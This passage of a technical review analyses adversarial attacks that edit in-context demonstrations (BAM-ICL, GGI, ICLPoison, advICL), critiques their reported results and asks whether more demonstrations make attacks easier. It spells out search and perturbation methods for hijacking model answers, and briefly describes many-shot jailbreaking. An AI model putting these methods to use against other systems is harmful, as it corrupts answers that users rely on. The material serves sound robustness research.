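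| Demonstration | ‖eᵢ‖ | ‖δᵢ‖ | Relative movement | Share γᵢ | Learned limit εᵢ | Equal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **2** | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| **3** | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The first two demonstrations moved equally far, but the second's share is half the first's because its embedding is twice as long. The online limits are also relative to embedding length, so the first demonstration may move by up to 0.30 × 10 = 3 units, the second by 0.15 × 20 = 3 and the third by 0.15 × 10 = 1.5.

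Chu and colleagues average the shares over several runs with different demonstrations. The average can record that changes in some positions in the prompt affect the answer more than others, but it can't contain information about particular sentences, since the attacker will meet new ones online. Consistent with this, they note that shuffling the demonstrations can weaken the attack. They also found that budget profiles for the same task differ between models, so a plan made for one model isn't necessarily the best for another.

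### Editing each demonstration as it arrives

Online, the attacker looks up the limit for the current position. To choose which tokens to change, at most three per demonstration, they perturb each token's embedding separately by gradient steps and select the tokens whose embeddings move furthest. They then run projected gradient descent on the demonstration within that limit, keeping all earlier edits in the prompt.

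The perturbed point in embedding space usually belongs to no word, so the attacker has to find a real word to put in the prompt. The attacker lists the dictionary words whose embeddings lie within the limit around the original, keeps the k words closest to the perturbed point, runs the model with each, and chooses the one that gives the highest loss. GGI also uses the gradient to narrow the candidates and then runs the model to choose among them.

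If a limit is very tight, there may be no replacement word within it, so the demonstration stays unchanged. This suggests one way unequal limits could help. Suppose the nearest usable replacement in each demonstration in the example above were at a relative distance of 0.25. The attacker couldn't edit any of the demonstrations with equal limits of 0.20, but could edit the first one with the learned limits.

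The description of the online stage omits how the attacker computes the loss. The offline loss depends on the query's correct answer, but the attacker hasn't seen the query during the online stage, and the prompt in the pseudocode contains only the demonstrations so far. The attacker could add a sample query or try to make the model mispredict the current demonstration's label, but the pseudocode specifies neither.

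### Learned budgets against equal ones

Chu and colleagues compared BAM-ICL with two alternatives, one that also edits the demonstrations in sequence but gives them equal budgets, and one that edits all of them jointly. The table shows ASRs on OPT-6.7B, an open model from 2022, with three demonstrations. OLID is a collection of tweets that the model must classify as offensive or not. The paper's definition of ASR counts demonstrations instead of queries.

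| | Equal budgets | BAM-ICL | Joint editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | 33.5% | 42.0% | 64.6% |
| **AG's News** | 15.4% | 22.5% | 35.7% |
| **OLID** | 23.8% | 32.5% | 49.0% |

BAM-ICL beat equal budgets by 6 to 11 points in all 24 comparisons in the main table, which covers four sizes of OPT, three datasets and two prompt lengths. The reported spread of each attack success rate is mostly 2 to 4 points, so an advantage this consistent is unlikely to be noise.

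An attacker who edits all the demonstrations jointly can revise the first after seeing the last. On SST-2, joint editing beat equal budgets by 31 points, while the learned budget beat them by only 8.5.

Joint editing may also have had a looser limit. Offline, the budget applies to the length of all the changes combined into one vector, which is √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3 in the example above. Online, the individual limits must add up to the budget, and the same changes total 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Ignoring the division by embedding length, the offline rule permits changes √N times as large when all N are equal, or about 1.7 times as large with three demonstrations. If the experiments used the same ε under both rules, as the pseudocode suggests, some of joint editing's lead comes from this difference.

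GGI, which also edits all demonstrations together, had a slightly higher ASR than BAM-ICL on AG's News with four demonstrations. Chu and colleagues accept the lower ASR as a trade-off for editing in sequence and avoiding conspicuous suffixes.

The benefit of learned budgets depends on how much the attacker may change. The appendix includes these ASRs for OPT-13B on SST-2 with four demonstrations:

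| | Equal budgets | BAM-ICL | Joint editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High ε, most tokens edited** | 32.1% | 42.9% | 61.5% |
| **Low ε, most tokens edited** | 17.6% | 25.8% | 37.3% |
| **High ε, fewest tokens edited** | 8.0% | 10.5% | 14.6% |

The smallest number of tokens is apparently one per demonstration, and the largest is three. With the smallest number, all three attacks usually failed, and the learned budget helped little. On OPT-1.3B with eight demonstrations, equal budgets did slightly better than the learned budget, at 10.7% to 10.3%.

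Another test on four reasoning tasks, again with an OPT model, gave mixed results. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 54.6% with equal budgets and to 39.6% with BAM-ICL. On WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy was nearly the same under both attacks, at 40.2% and 40.1%.

These experiments show that the learned division beats an equal one, but they don't test any other unequal division. A simple rule, such as giving most of the budget to the first demonstration, might do just as well without the offline stage. Editing a demonstration took 0.41 times as long as with joint editing when only the online work was counted, but 1.09 times as long when the offline work was included.

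There are also two oddities in the published numbers. The first is that ASRs differ widely between tables. A table on reusing budget profiles gives BAM-ICL an ASR of 93% for OPT on SST-2 with four demonstrations and three edited tokens per demonstration, and 61% with one edited token per demonstration. In the appendix tables for OPT-1.3B and OPT-13B, the highest ASRs for the same two settings are 48% and 10%. The paper does not explain the difference.

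The second concerns accuracy without an attack. In the main table, all twelve clean accuracies rise by exactly 2.00 points when the number of demonstrations increases from 3 to 12. OPT-6.7B, for example, goes from 89.16% to 91.16% on SST-2 and from 73.20% to 75.20% on AG's News. Separate measurements would normally give slightly different increases. In the appendix, which covers two OPT models, the increases from 4 to 8 demonstrations range from 0.59 to 0.97 points. The appendix doesn't explain the identical increases in the main table.

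### Edits that turn praise into criticism

Chu and colleagues show a successful BAM-ICL attack on SST-2 with four demonstrations. The attack changes the wording of each demonstration but keeps its label. "Excruciatingly unfunny and pitifully unromantic", labelled negative, becomes "Wonderfully hilarious and marvelously unromantic". In a demonstration labelled positive, "stirring, funny" becomes "dreadful, tragic". In the other two, "poorly acted" becomes "superbly acted" and "stunning" becomes "tedious". The model then labels a positive query negative.

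After these edits, the labels of all four demonstrations look wrong. A model that learned the task from them would correctly conclude that praise should be labeled "negative" and give the answer that counts here as a successful attack. The example is indistinguishable from label flipping, even though the attacker changed no labels.

The distance limit does not prevent this, since words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings. Chu and colleagues chose the printed examples because they were especially convincing, so those examples don't show how often BAM-ICL reverses a sentence's meaning. If it does so often, then a larger budget helps the attack partly by letting it mislabel more demonstrations. GGI avoids this problem because it leaves the original sentence intact and only adds a suffix of a word or two.

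### Linear functions, where the attacker can solve for the edit

Chu and colleagues also tried their budgets on a small transformer trained on numbers. Each demonstration is a list of 20 numbers, x, and an output, y = w · x. The weights w are the same throughout the prompt, and the model has to work out the output for a new x. An attacker can change the numbers by any amount and doesn't need to map them back to words. Over 64 repetitions, the learned budget increased the model's error on the queries more than an equal budget did.

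In this setting, an attacker may not even need to search. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) proves that changing a single token is enough to hijack a transformer with one linear layer. Earlier work had shown that such a transformer can carry out gradient descent on its demonstrations. A simplified version, with one step of gradient descent from zero weights and a step size η, makes the weakness easy to see. The prediction for a query x is

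```
ŷ = (η/N) · [ y₁(x₁·x) + … + y_N(x_N·x) ]
```

The attacker wants the model to output t. They add c copies of the query to the first demonstration's input, so that x₁ becomes x₁ + c·x. This adds (η/N) · y₁ · c · ‖x‖² to the prediction, so they need

```
c = N (t − ŷ) / ( η · y₁ · ‖x‖² )
```

With four demonstrations, η = 1, y₁ = 2, ‖x‖² = 1 and a prediction of 0.5, adding c = 5 copies of the query to x₁ raises the prediction to 3. Other values of c can reach any other target if y₁ and x are nonzero. The gradient of the prediction with respect to x₁ points along the query, and because the prediction is linear in x₁, one step along the gradient can reach the target exactly. With text, the gradient is only a rough guide, so GGI and BAM-ICL have to check their candidates.

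Calculating the change requires the query. Unless the change is perpendicular to w, it also makes the demonstration false, because the correct output for the altered input is no longer y₁. The numerical experiments therefore can't separate the effect of a small disturbance from the effect of a wrong example any better than the experiments on film reviews can.

### A black-box attack that needs gradients

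Chu and colleagues call this attack black-box, although every gradient step requires access to some model's internals. The attacker could compute the gradients on a surrogate, which is consistent with the paper's description of the offline stage as a simulation of the target. But the main experiments attack open models whose gradients the researchers could compute, and in the appendix they justify learning a separate budget profile for each model by showing that the profiles differ. Learning the target's profile this way requires the target's gradients, so the results on the OPT models are best read as white-box. The researchers also submitted demonstrations built on OPT to DeepSeek's chat service, a test that fits the black-box label.

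## Can demonstrations be corrupted without knowing the query or the correct answer to attack?

The attacks on text described so far all try to raise or lower the score of some answer. Wang and colleagues lower the score of the query's correct label, and Zhou and colleagues raise the score of a label they have chosen. Both need the real query, or at least sample queries, to measure those scores. ICLPoison, which He and colleagues posted in February 2024 and published at the NAACL conference in April 2025, doesn't use answer scores. Instead, the attacker edits each demonstration to change the model's internal state as much as possible, on the assumption that a model in a very different state will give worse answers.

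### The vector at the last arrow

Each layer of a transformer produces a vector for every token in the prompt. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last token, so the demonstrations can affect the prediction only through that vector.

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tested how much information about the task these vectors contain. One of its prompts is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", and the correct answer is "Yellow". The researchers ran the model on the demonstrations followed by a stand-in query, "Plum", and copied the vector at the last arrow from a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without demonstrations and inserted the copied vector at the same layer. Across 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, the models kept 80% to 90% of their usual accuracy. Without demonstrations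 or the inserted vector, they reached only 10% to 20%.

The inserted vector could override the demonstrations. When the prompt demonstrated one task and the vector came from another, the model performed the vector's task correctly 77% to 95% of the time. ICLPoison's attacker cannot insert vectors into someone else's model, but every edit to a demonstration slightly changes the vectors the model computes.

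### Noise in one layer or in all of them

In their preprint, He and colleagues first tested whether disturbing these vectors harms accuracy. They gave LLaMA-2-7B five SST-2 demonstrations and added random noise to the vectors at the last arrow. The spread of the noise was 0.1, 0.3 or 1 times the natural spread of the vectors. They added it either to only the layer that best carries the task or to every layer.

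Accuracy fell more when every layer received noise. He and colleagues concluded that an attack should change all the layers and not just one.

The comparison is uneven, though, because LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers, so the second condition added noise 32 times as often as the first. The result does not show whether a fixed amount of disturbance does more harm when it is spread out. The published version omits the test but keeps the objective it motivated.

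### Making the smallest change as large as possible

During the search, the prompt contains only one demonstration, with input x and label y, and a stand-in query q from the same task:

```
x → y
q →
```

Let h_l(x) be the vector at the final arrow in layer l, and x′ an edited version of x. The attacker computes

```
d_l(x, x′) = ‖ h_l(x)/‖h_l(x)‖ − h_l(x′)/‖h_l(x′)‖ ‖

D(x, x′)   = the smallest of  d_1(x, x′), …, d_L(x, x′)
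```

and looks for the permitted edit with the largest D. Vectors in some layers are much longer than in others, so the formula first scales each one to length 1. That leaves only the change in direction, which ranges from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal. A value of 1 means that the vector has turned by 60 degrees.

Here is how the attacker would choose between two edits in a model with three layers, with invented numbers:

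| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Smallest change D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edit A** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Edit B** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The attacker picks edit B, although edit A changes two of the three layers far more.

In a real model, the smallest change probably tends to occur in the earliest layers, where the vector at the arrow still mostly represents the arrow. If so, the search mainly favors edits that change the vector in those layers, and gives little weight to the middle layers, which Hendel et al. found to carry the task. He et al. do not report which layer sets the minimum.

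The label y appears in the prompt as text, but D does not depend on any label's score, and the attacker never needs the right answer to q. The stand-in query can be any input of the right kind. Hendel and colleagues give some reason to expect this to work. They extracted 50 vectors per task, using different demonstrations and stand-in queries, and the vectors for each task formed a distinct cluster.

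The drawback is that the attack does not specifically aim for wrong answers. A change in the vector counts equally whether it pushes the model towards a wrong label, pushes it towards the right one, or leaves the answer unchanged.

### Three kinds of edit

He and colleagues tried three kinds of edit, each with a budget of five changes per demonstration. The examples below are theirs, with the first cut to a fragment:

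| Edit | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | price of crude oil surged | price of coarse oil surging |
| Character replacement | the worthy successor to a better tomorrow | t)eCworthy sucSessor to a bettnr toGorrow |
| Adversarial suffix | The tree gradually dropped its fruit to the ground. | … to the ground.Anti Africa OH Min== |

The synonym, character and suffix attacks all use a greedy search. For synonyms, the attacker ranks the words by deleting each in turn, as in advICL, but measures D instead of the fall in the correct label's score. For each of the top five words in turn, they try the nearest neighbours in GloVe, a table of word embeddings, and keep the one that gives the largest D. Character replacement works the same way with single characters, which can be replaced with letters, digits, punctuation marks or spaces. For a suffix there is nothing to delete,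 so the attacker starts with five random tokens and goes through the positions in order, trying every token in the vocabulary at each.

Unlike advICL, which required each edited demonstration to stay similar to the original, ICLPoison limits only the number of changes. SST-2 sentences average 14.8 tokens, so five word swaps can replace a third or more of a sentence.

The replacements also aren't always synonyms. In one printed example, "United States" becomes "West States". The search may well favour non-synonyms, because the attacker keeps whichever neighbour disrupts the model most.

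Making five edits to one SST-2 sentence took 197 seconds when the edits changed characters, 343 when they swapped in synonyms and 571 when they added suffixes. He and colleagues point out that an attacker can do this work in advance. But SST-2 has about 67,000 training sentences, and adding suffixes to them one at a time would take more than a year, so the experiments presumably used a sample or many machines.

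The running times also fit the pseudocode poorly. The suffix search took only three times as long as the character search, although LLaMA-2-7B's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and there are only about a hundred possible characters. Either the suffix search tested far more candidates at once or it covered only part of the vocabulary.

### Results on open models

For the main experiment, He and colleagues altered the whole set of examples, drew five demonstrations from it at random for each query, and averaged accuracy over five runs. As a baseline, they left the texts unchanged and replaced every label with a random one. The table shows LLaMA-2-7B's percentage accuracy. In CoLA, the task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English; in Poem, to identify the sentiment of a line of verse; and in Emo, to identify the emotion in a Twitter message. The last column shows the accuracy of picking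 labels at random.

| | Clean | Random labels | Synonym | Character | Suffix | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | 88.6 | 82.1 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 | 50 |
| **CoLA** | 63.8 | 55.5 | 15.3 | 22.7 | 13.6 | 50 |
| **Poem** | 62.9 | 51.4 | 18.1 | 23.3 | 17.2 | 33 |
| **Emo** | 73.1 | 43.6 | 11.9 | 17.5 | 12.7 | 25 |
| **AG's News** | 73.2 | 57.0 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 | 25 |

Character replacement did the least damage on all five tasks, as expected, since five characters are a smaller change than five words or tokens. Random labels did much less harm than any of the edits. He et al. report that random labels lower accuracy by less than 7%, which is true for SST-2 on this model, but accuracy on Emo fell by almost 30 points.

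Five other open models, with 2.8 to 7 billion parameters, gave much the same results. For each model, He and colleagues built the edits on that model and used the same template in the attack and the test. Their attacker is supposed to know neither, so these figures are for a better-informed attacker than the one they describe. (Edits built on LLaMA-2-7B did much less damage to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

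As with advICL, the experiments include no random edits, so it is unclear how much the search for the largest D contributes.

### How can accuracy fall so far below guessing?

LLaMA-2-7B scored 18.5% on SST-2 with synonym edits, whereas guessing or always giving the same answer would score about 50%. All 90 results, from six models, five tasks and three kinds of edit, are below the guessing rate and lie between 9.6% and 26.8%.

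One explanation is that the model reversed its answers. If every reply was either "positive" or "negative", swapping them would give 81.5% accuracy. Assuming equal numbers of each label and of each kind of error, the model's answers would still carry 0.31 bits of information about a review's label, compared with 0.49 before the attack. The attack would have preserved most of the model's ability to tell good reviews from bad ones but reversed its answers. It is hard to see why an attack that pushes in no particular direction would do this.

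Synonym edits could lower accuracy by reversing the meaning of many demonstrations, since the unchanged labels would then be wrong. But suffixes lowered accuracy to 20.4%, although they left the original sentences unchanged. Even flipping the labels doesn't reliably reverse a model's answers, as Wei and colleagues found with the older GPT-3 models.

The other explanation is that the model often wrote something other than a label. Wang et al. compared only the scores of the label words, so their models could not give any other answer. He et al. say in a footnote that they used each model's default generation scheme, which suggests that the model could write anything. If they counted every reply other than the correct label as wrong, accuracy could fall to zero without any reversal. A score of 18.5% could mean that the model produced a valid label 37% of the time and guessed between the two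 labels, or that it produced one 21% of the time and chose between them with its usual accuracy.

The test with smaller budgets fits this second explanation better. These are LLaMA-2-7B's accuracies on SST-2, in per cent:

| Number of edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Synonym** | 88.6 | 70.1 | 52.9 | 39.1 | 26.4 | 18.5 |
| **Character** | 88.6 | 73.5 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 32.7 | 26.8 |
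| **Suffix** | 88.6 | 69.3 | 50.8 | 34.9 | 25.1 | 20.4 |

Accuracy keeps falling past 50%, where it should level off if the edits were making the model guess. Each additional synonym removes between a fifth and a third of the remaining correct answers, as expected if each edit made the model a little more likely to write something irrelevant.

The similar lows across tasks support the same conclusion. Reversal is a natural explanation with two labels, but AG's News has four topics, so no topic has a single opposite, and accuracy there also falls well below guessing. The range is also close to the 10% to 20% that Hendel and colleagues measured without demonstrations. Their tasks had many possible answers, so a model that didn't know the task was unlikely to give the right one. A classifier that can output any text is in a similar position, although the similar numbers could be a coincidence.

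He and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, and the result does not fit. This method normally adjusts the scores of the label words so that an input with no content favours none of them, then picks the highest, so it can only return a label. With calibration, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 rose to 90.4% with clean demonstrations, but with synonym edits it was 19.2%, almost the same as without calibration. If they used calibration in the normal way, the edits made the model choose the wrong label for most inputs. However, He and colleagues do not explain how they combined calibration with free generation, so they may have used it in some other way.

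On balance, replies outside the label set seem the likelier cause, but the calibration result keeps reversal open.

This affects how ICLPoison compares with other attacks. Wang and colleagues' attack on unknown queries left LLaMA-7B with 55.3% accuracy on SST-2, compared with 18.5% under ICLPoison. If one experiment allowed only two answers and the other allowed any text, both models may have lost about the same amount of information about the reviews, despite the large gap in accuracy.

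### Two versions with the same numbers

The 2025 publication does not resolve the puzzle. Its main results for open models are identical to those in the 2024 preprint, including the standard errors, so they appear to come from the same runs. Neither version reports accuracy for each label or the number of replies that were not labels. The published version adds tests of calibration and smaller budgets, but these only make the question more precise.

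The reported figures contain small inconsistencies that don't change the overall findings. The preprint and the published version both give LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on Emo with synonym edits as 11.9% in the main table but 14.9% in three other tables for the same setting. When the attacker altered only 10% or 20% of the SST-2 examples, accuracy fell by over 7% and 15% according to the preprint, but by over 10% and 19% according to the published version, which lists accuracies of 75.6% and 67.1% with synonym edits.

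Both versions link to an anonymous code repository. Code can show how a program scores a reply that is not a label, but counting how often a model gave such a reply would require the saved replies or a new run.

A later study of the same threat, *From Theory to Practice* (Jhuma and Faisal, 2025), doesn't help answer the question because its predictions apparently didn't come from a language model. Jhuma and Faisal made random synonym swaps and inserted negations in demonstrations for classifying tweets about a respiratory virus as positive, negative or neutral. They describe the model as Zephyr-7B-β but say that a placeholder function simulated its predictions. Accuracy was 33.4% with the original demonstrations and 36.9% with the altered ones, and 67.4% of the predictions changed. Random guesses among three labels are right a third of the time, and two independent guesses differ two-thirds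 of the time, so these figures are about what random guessing would produce.

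## Does the attack get easier as demonstrations are added?

Wang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that in-context learning becomes less robust as the number of demonstrations grows. Zhou and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Chu and colleagues later reached similar conclusions about their own attacks. If they are right, a user who adds examples to make a model more accurate also makes it easier to attack.

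Attack success rates usually rise as demonstrations are added, but in most of these experiments the longer prompt also gives the attacker more text to edit. The success rate can also rise even when the model's accuracy under attack stays the same.

### From one shot to twelve

These are the ASRs of advICL, which tunes typos and word swaps to one query, with 1, 4 and 8 demonstrations, in per cent:

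| | DBpedia | RTE | TREC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT2-XL** | 81 → 99 → 99 | 63 → 93 → 98 | 25 → 61 → 76 | 14 → 62 → 82 |
| **LLaMA-7B** | 59 → 91 → 98 | 78 → 100 → 100 | 42 → 78 → 91 | 42 → 44 → 56 |
| **Vicuna-7B** | 48 → 88 → 96 | 58 → 92 → 99 | 33 → 79 → 79 | 28 → 45 → 67 |

The unrounded attack success rates rise at every step for every model and dataset, though the rise for Vicuna-7B on TREC is only 0.3 points from four shots to eight. Wang and colleagues also tried a second, minimal template for SST-2. With it, the rates started higher and again rose with more shots, from 81% with one shot to 87% with eight for LLaMA-7B, and from 49% to 96% for GPT2-XL.

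GGI, which uses gradients to find suffixes, improves even more sharply on some models. The next table shows accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations. The attacker wants the answer "positive", so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The last column shows results for the greedy search without gradients.

| | No attack | GGI | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OPT-6.7B** | 87.8 → 93.8 → 93.0 | 0.0 → 2.0 → 0.2 | 25.0 → 39.0 → 2.0 |
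| **Vicuna-7B** | 81.2 → 81.4 → 82.6 | 42.2 → 19.0 → 0.8 | 83.4 → 87.0 → 80.0 |
| **LLaMA-13B** | 76.4 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 37.8 → 13.4 → 0.0 | 41.4 → 3.0 → 0.0 |
| **LLaMA3.1-8b** | 86.0 → 91.6 → 81.0 | 73.4 → 8.2 → 0.0 | 53.0 → 88.4 → 84.8 |

With eight suffixes, GGI defeated all four models almost completely. The greedy search did not always improve as demonstrations were added. On LLaMA3.1-8b, it beat GGI with two demonstrations but had almost no effect with four or eight. More suffixes mean more possible combinations, which helps an attacker only if the search can find effective ones.

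GGI did not always work better with more demonstrations either. On AG's News, where the target was "tech", LLaMA-7B correctly classified an average of 6.7% of the articles on the other three topics with four altered demonstrations, but 28.5% with eight. Zhou and colleagues cite the table with these figures as evidence that more demonstrations make a model easier to hijack. The GPT2-XL results in the table support that claim, but those for LLaMA-7B contradict it.

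BAM-ICL, the attack with a learned budget, gains only a little. When Chu and colleagues went from 3 demonstrations to 12, its ASR rose by 4 to 6 points in each of 12 combinations of model and dataset. For OPT-6.7B on SST-2, for example, it went from 42.0% to 47.6%. Each figure has a spread of 2 to 4 points, so one such rise could be chance, but 12 out of 12 probably aren't. (These are the same columns in which every clean accuracy differs by exactly 2.00 points, which is a reason for some caution.)

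He and colleagues tested ICLPoison on LLaMA-2-7B with 3, 5 and 7 demonstrations, all of them altered. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| | Clean | Synonym | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | 84.5 → 88.6 → 92.7 | 14.3 → 18.5 → 19.3 | 19.6 → 20.4 → 21.7 |
| **CoLA** | 63.2 → 63.8 → 63.1 | 16.5 → 15.3 → 14.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 → 13.2 |
| **Poem** | 61.0 → 62.9 → 66.7 | 16.9 → 18.1 → 19.5 | 15.6 → 17.2 → 18.3 |
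| **Emo** | 58.0 → 73.1 → 79.2 | 11.5 → 14.9 → 11.7 | 7.9 → 12.7 → 11.3 |
| **AG's News** | 66.9 → 73.2 → 78.0 | 12.9 → 13.6 → 13.2 | 9.5 → 11.9 → 11.6 |

They conclude that more examples lead to "easier manipulation and stronger poisoning effect". Yet when character edits are included, accuracy under attack was slightly higher with seven demonstrations than with three in 14 of 15 cases. The gap between clean and poisoned accuracy widened on most tasks, but only because clean accuracy rose.

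Transferable-advICL, which builds one set of edits for many queries, has the most mixed record. Here are its results on LLaMA-7B with 1, 4 and 8 demonstrations:

| | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DBpedia** | 63.2 → 75.8 → 78.6 | 17.1 → 16.9 → 21.7 | 73% → 77% → 72% |
| **SST-2** | 66.6 → 82.6 → 93.7 | 56.3 → 55.5 → 55.3 | 15% → 33% → 41% |
| **TREC** | 55.4 → 52.3 → 59.4 | 43.4 → 31.0 → 29.7 | 22% → 41% → 50% |
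| **RTE** | 66.7 → 65.3 → 63.9 | 53.3 → 56.3 → 57.7 | 20% → 14% → 10% |

Only on TREC do more demonstrations clearly help this attacker. On RTE the attack gets weaker by either measure.

### More accuracy to lose

Part of the rise in attack success rate (ASR) comes from how it is calculated. ASR is roughly 1 − (attack accuracy / clean accuracy), so it rises when clean accuracy rises, even if attack accuracy doesn't change.

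Rising clean accuracy accounts for the whole increase in ASR in one of the advICL results. On SST-2, LLaMA-7B's clean accuracy rose from 69.0% with one demonstration to 92.2% with eight, while its attack accuracy was 40.0% with one and 40.2% with eight. The ASR therefore rose from 42% to 56%, but it would have stayed at 42% if clean accuracy had stayed at 69.0%. Transferable-advICL on SST-2 is similar, with the relative fall in accuracy nearly tripling while attack accuracy stays at about 55% or 56%. That attack may also have had little room to lower accuracy further, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

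Whether the attack gets easier depends on whether ease is measured by the drop in accuracy or by the accuracy that remains. The attack lowers accuracy by 29 points with one demonstration and by 52 points with eight, but accuracy under attack is about 40% in both cases. The drop is larger with eight demonstrations because the model is much more accurate with eight when there is no attack.

Clean accuracy can't explain most of the other results. In the other 11 combinations in the advICL table, attack accuracy fell from one shot to eight. For GPT2-XL on TREC, clean accuracy rose from 20.0% to 31.4% while attack accuracy fell from 14.8% to 7.4%. If clean accuracy had stayed at 20.0%, the ASR with eight shots would have been 63% instead of 76%, so about three-quarters of the increase from 25% would remain.

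Clean accuracy fell in four combinations. On DBpedia, Vicuna-7B's clean accuracy fell from 77.2% to 41.4%, yet the ASR doubled. By the formula, lower clean accuracy reduces the ASR if attack accuracy stays the same. But a model that is getting worse at a task may also be less sure of the answers it still gets right, which would make those answers easier to flip.

### Is every demonstration another chance?

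It helps to have a rough idea of how fast success *should* grow. Suppose that each demonstration gives the attacker an independent chance p of flipping the answer. The attacker fails only if all N chances fail, so

```
ASR with N demonstrations = 1 − (1 − p)^N
```

The 1-shot ASR gives p. For LLaMA-7B on DBpedia, p is 0.594, and the prediction for four shots is 1 − 0.406⁴, or 97%. Here are some predictions next to the ASRs that Wang and colleagues measured:

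| | 1 shot | 4 shots, predicted | 4 shots, measured | 8 shots, predicted | 8 shots, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-7B, DBpedia** | 59% | 97% | 91% | 99.9% | 98% |
| **LLaMA-7B, TREC** | 42% | 89% | 78% | 99% | 91% |
| **LLaMA-7B, SST-2** | 42% | 89% | 44% | 99% | 56% |
| **Vicuna-7B, SST-2** | 28% | 73% | 45% | 93% | 67% |
| **GPT2-XL, SST-2** | 14% | 46% | 62% | 70% | 82% |

Most measured rates fall short of the prediction. One can also turn the formula around and ask how many independent chances would produce the measured ASR with eight shots. In nine of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the answer is between 3 and 5.5. LLaMA-7B on SST-2 gets only 1.5 chances' worth out of eight demonstrations, while GPT2-XL on SST-2 gets 11. (LLaMA-7B on RTE reached 100%, which no finite number of chances would produce.)

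An obvious reason for the shortfall is that some queries are easier to flip than others. Imagine that half the queries flip 84% of the time when the attacker edits any one demonstration, and the other half never flip. With one demonstration the ASR is 42%. With four it is 50%, and more demonstrations can't raise it because the remaining queries never flip. Variation of this kind can only make the result lower than the prediction. LLaMA-7B on SST-2 looks a bit like this, with some reviews so plainly good or bad that edits elsewhere in the prompt don't matter. The number of such reviews depends on the wording of the prompt, though. With the second template, LLaMA-7B's attack accuracy was also roughly flat, but at 10% to 13% instead of 40%.

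The chances may also shrink as the prompt grows, if each demonstration has less influence when there are more of them.

advICL succeeded against GPT2-XL on SST-2 more often than predicted. This is possible because the chances of flipping the answer by editing each demonstration aren't independent. The edits accumulate, so four small shifts in the label scores can together cause a flip that none would cause alone.

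I would not read much into small differences from the prediction, because the 1-shot rate is a shaky basis for it. -- 

A prompt with one demonstration is unusual because it shows the model only one of the labels, and the ASR at each length counts a different set of queries. Large gaps between the predicted and measured ASR are harder to explain this way. BAM-ICL has one of the largest. If three demonstrations succeed 42% of the time, at least one of four independent groups of three should succeed 89% of the time, but the measured ASR for 12 demonstrations is 47.6%.

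### More text to edit

In advICL, the similarity limit applies to each demonstration separately, so an attacker with eight demonstrations can alter each one up to the full limit. Eight demonstrations also contain about eight times as many words to try than one does, and the search runs the model more often before it stops. GGI adds a suffix to every demonstration, and ICLPoison makes five changes to each, for a total of 15 changes with three demonstrations and 35 with seven.

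Successful advICL attacks seem to change more words when the prompt has more demonstrations. On SST-2, the edited prompts for LLaMA-7B had an average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with the original wording) of 92.5 with one demonstration and 92.6 with eight. The attack changed about the same share of a much longer text, and so several times as many words. On RTE, the score rose from 87.2 to 95.8, so the attack changed a smaller share of the text, though probably still more words in total.

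ICLPoison shows that extra edits don't always help. Its attacker made more than twice as many edits with seven demonstrations as with three, but the attack was no more effective. This may be because the attacker tunes each demonstration separately, so the edits aren't chosen to work together as they are in advICL and GGI.

One comparison comes close to holding the amount of editing fixed. In their test of reusing budget profiles, Chu and colleagues report these ASRs for an OPT model on SST-2:

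| Edited tokens per demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 61% | 78% |
| **2** | 75% | 89% |
| **3** | 93% | 99% |

Going from four demonstrations to eight, with one edited token in each, raises the ASR by 17 points, but it also doubles the number of edited tokens. Editing eight tokens in four demonstrations gives an ASR of 75%, so the extra tokens could account for 14 of the 17 points. For GPT2-XL, where the attack reused the profile learned on OPT, the extra tokens could account for 12 of 22 points by the same comparison.

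These figures suggest that most of the gain comes from editing more, but the evidence is weak because they have no error bars and are inconsistent with the same paper's appendix. In the appendix, going from four to eight demonstrations with the fewest edited tokens changed BAM-ICL's ASR by less than two points, and the ASR fell in two of 12 cases.

### Does the model lean more on its context?

The remaining explanation is that a model relies more on demonstrations when the prompt contains more of them. If so, altering them would do more damage even if the attacker had no extra text to alter.

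Results from He and colleagues' random-label baseline hint that the attack gets easier as demonstrations are added. Replacing the labels with random ones lowered LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on Emo by 23 points with three demonstrations and by 32 with seven. The loss also grew on SST-2, CoLA and AG's News, but shrank slightly on Poem. Where the loss grew, more of the model's correct answers depended on correct demonstrations, and an attacker can make those answers wrong. But seven demonstrations also contain more random labels than three, so this comparison has the same flaw as the others.

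Unedited text can also have more influence as more of it is added. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) reports that factually correct sentences placed before a question can lead a model to the wrong answer, and that this becomes more likely as the number of sentences increases. Deeper models needed more sentences to be misled. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. The score of a harmful answer improves as a power law in the number of examples, which *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) confirmed on Llama3.1-8b-Instruct.

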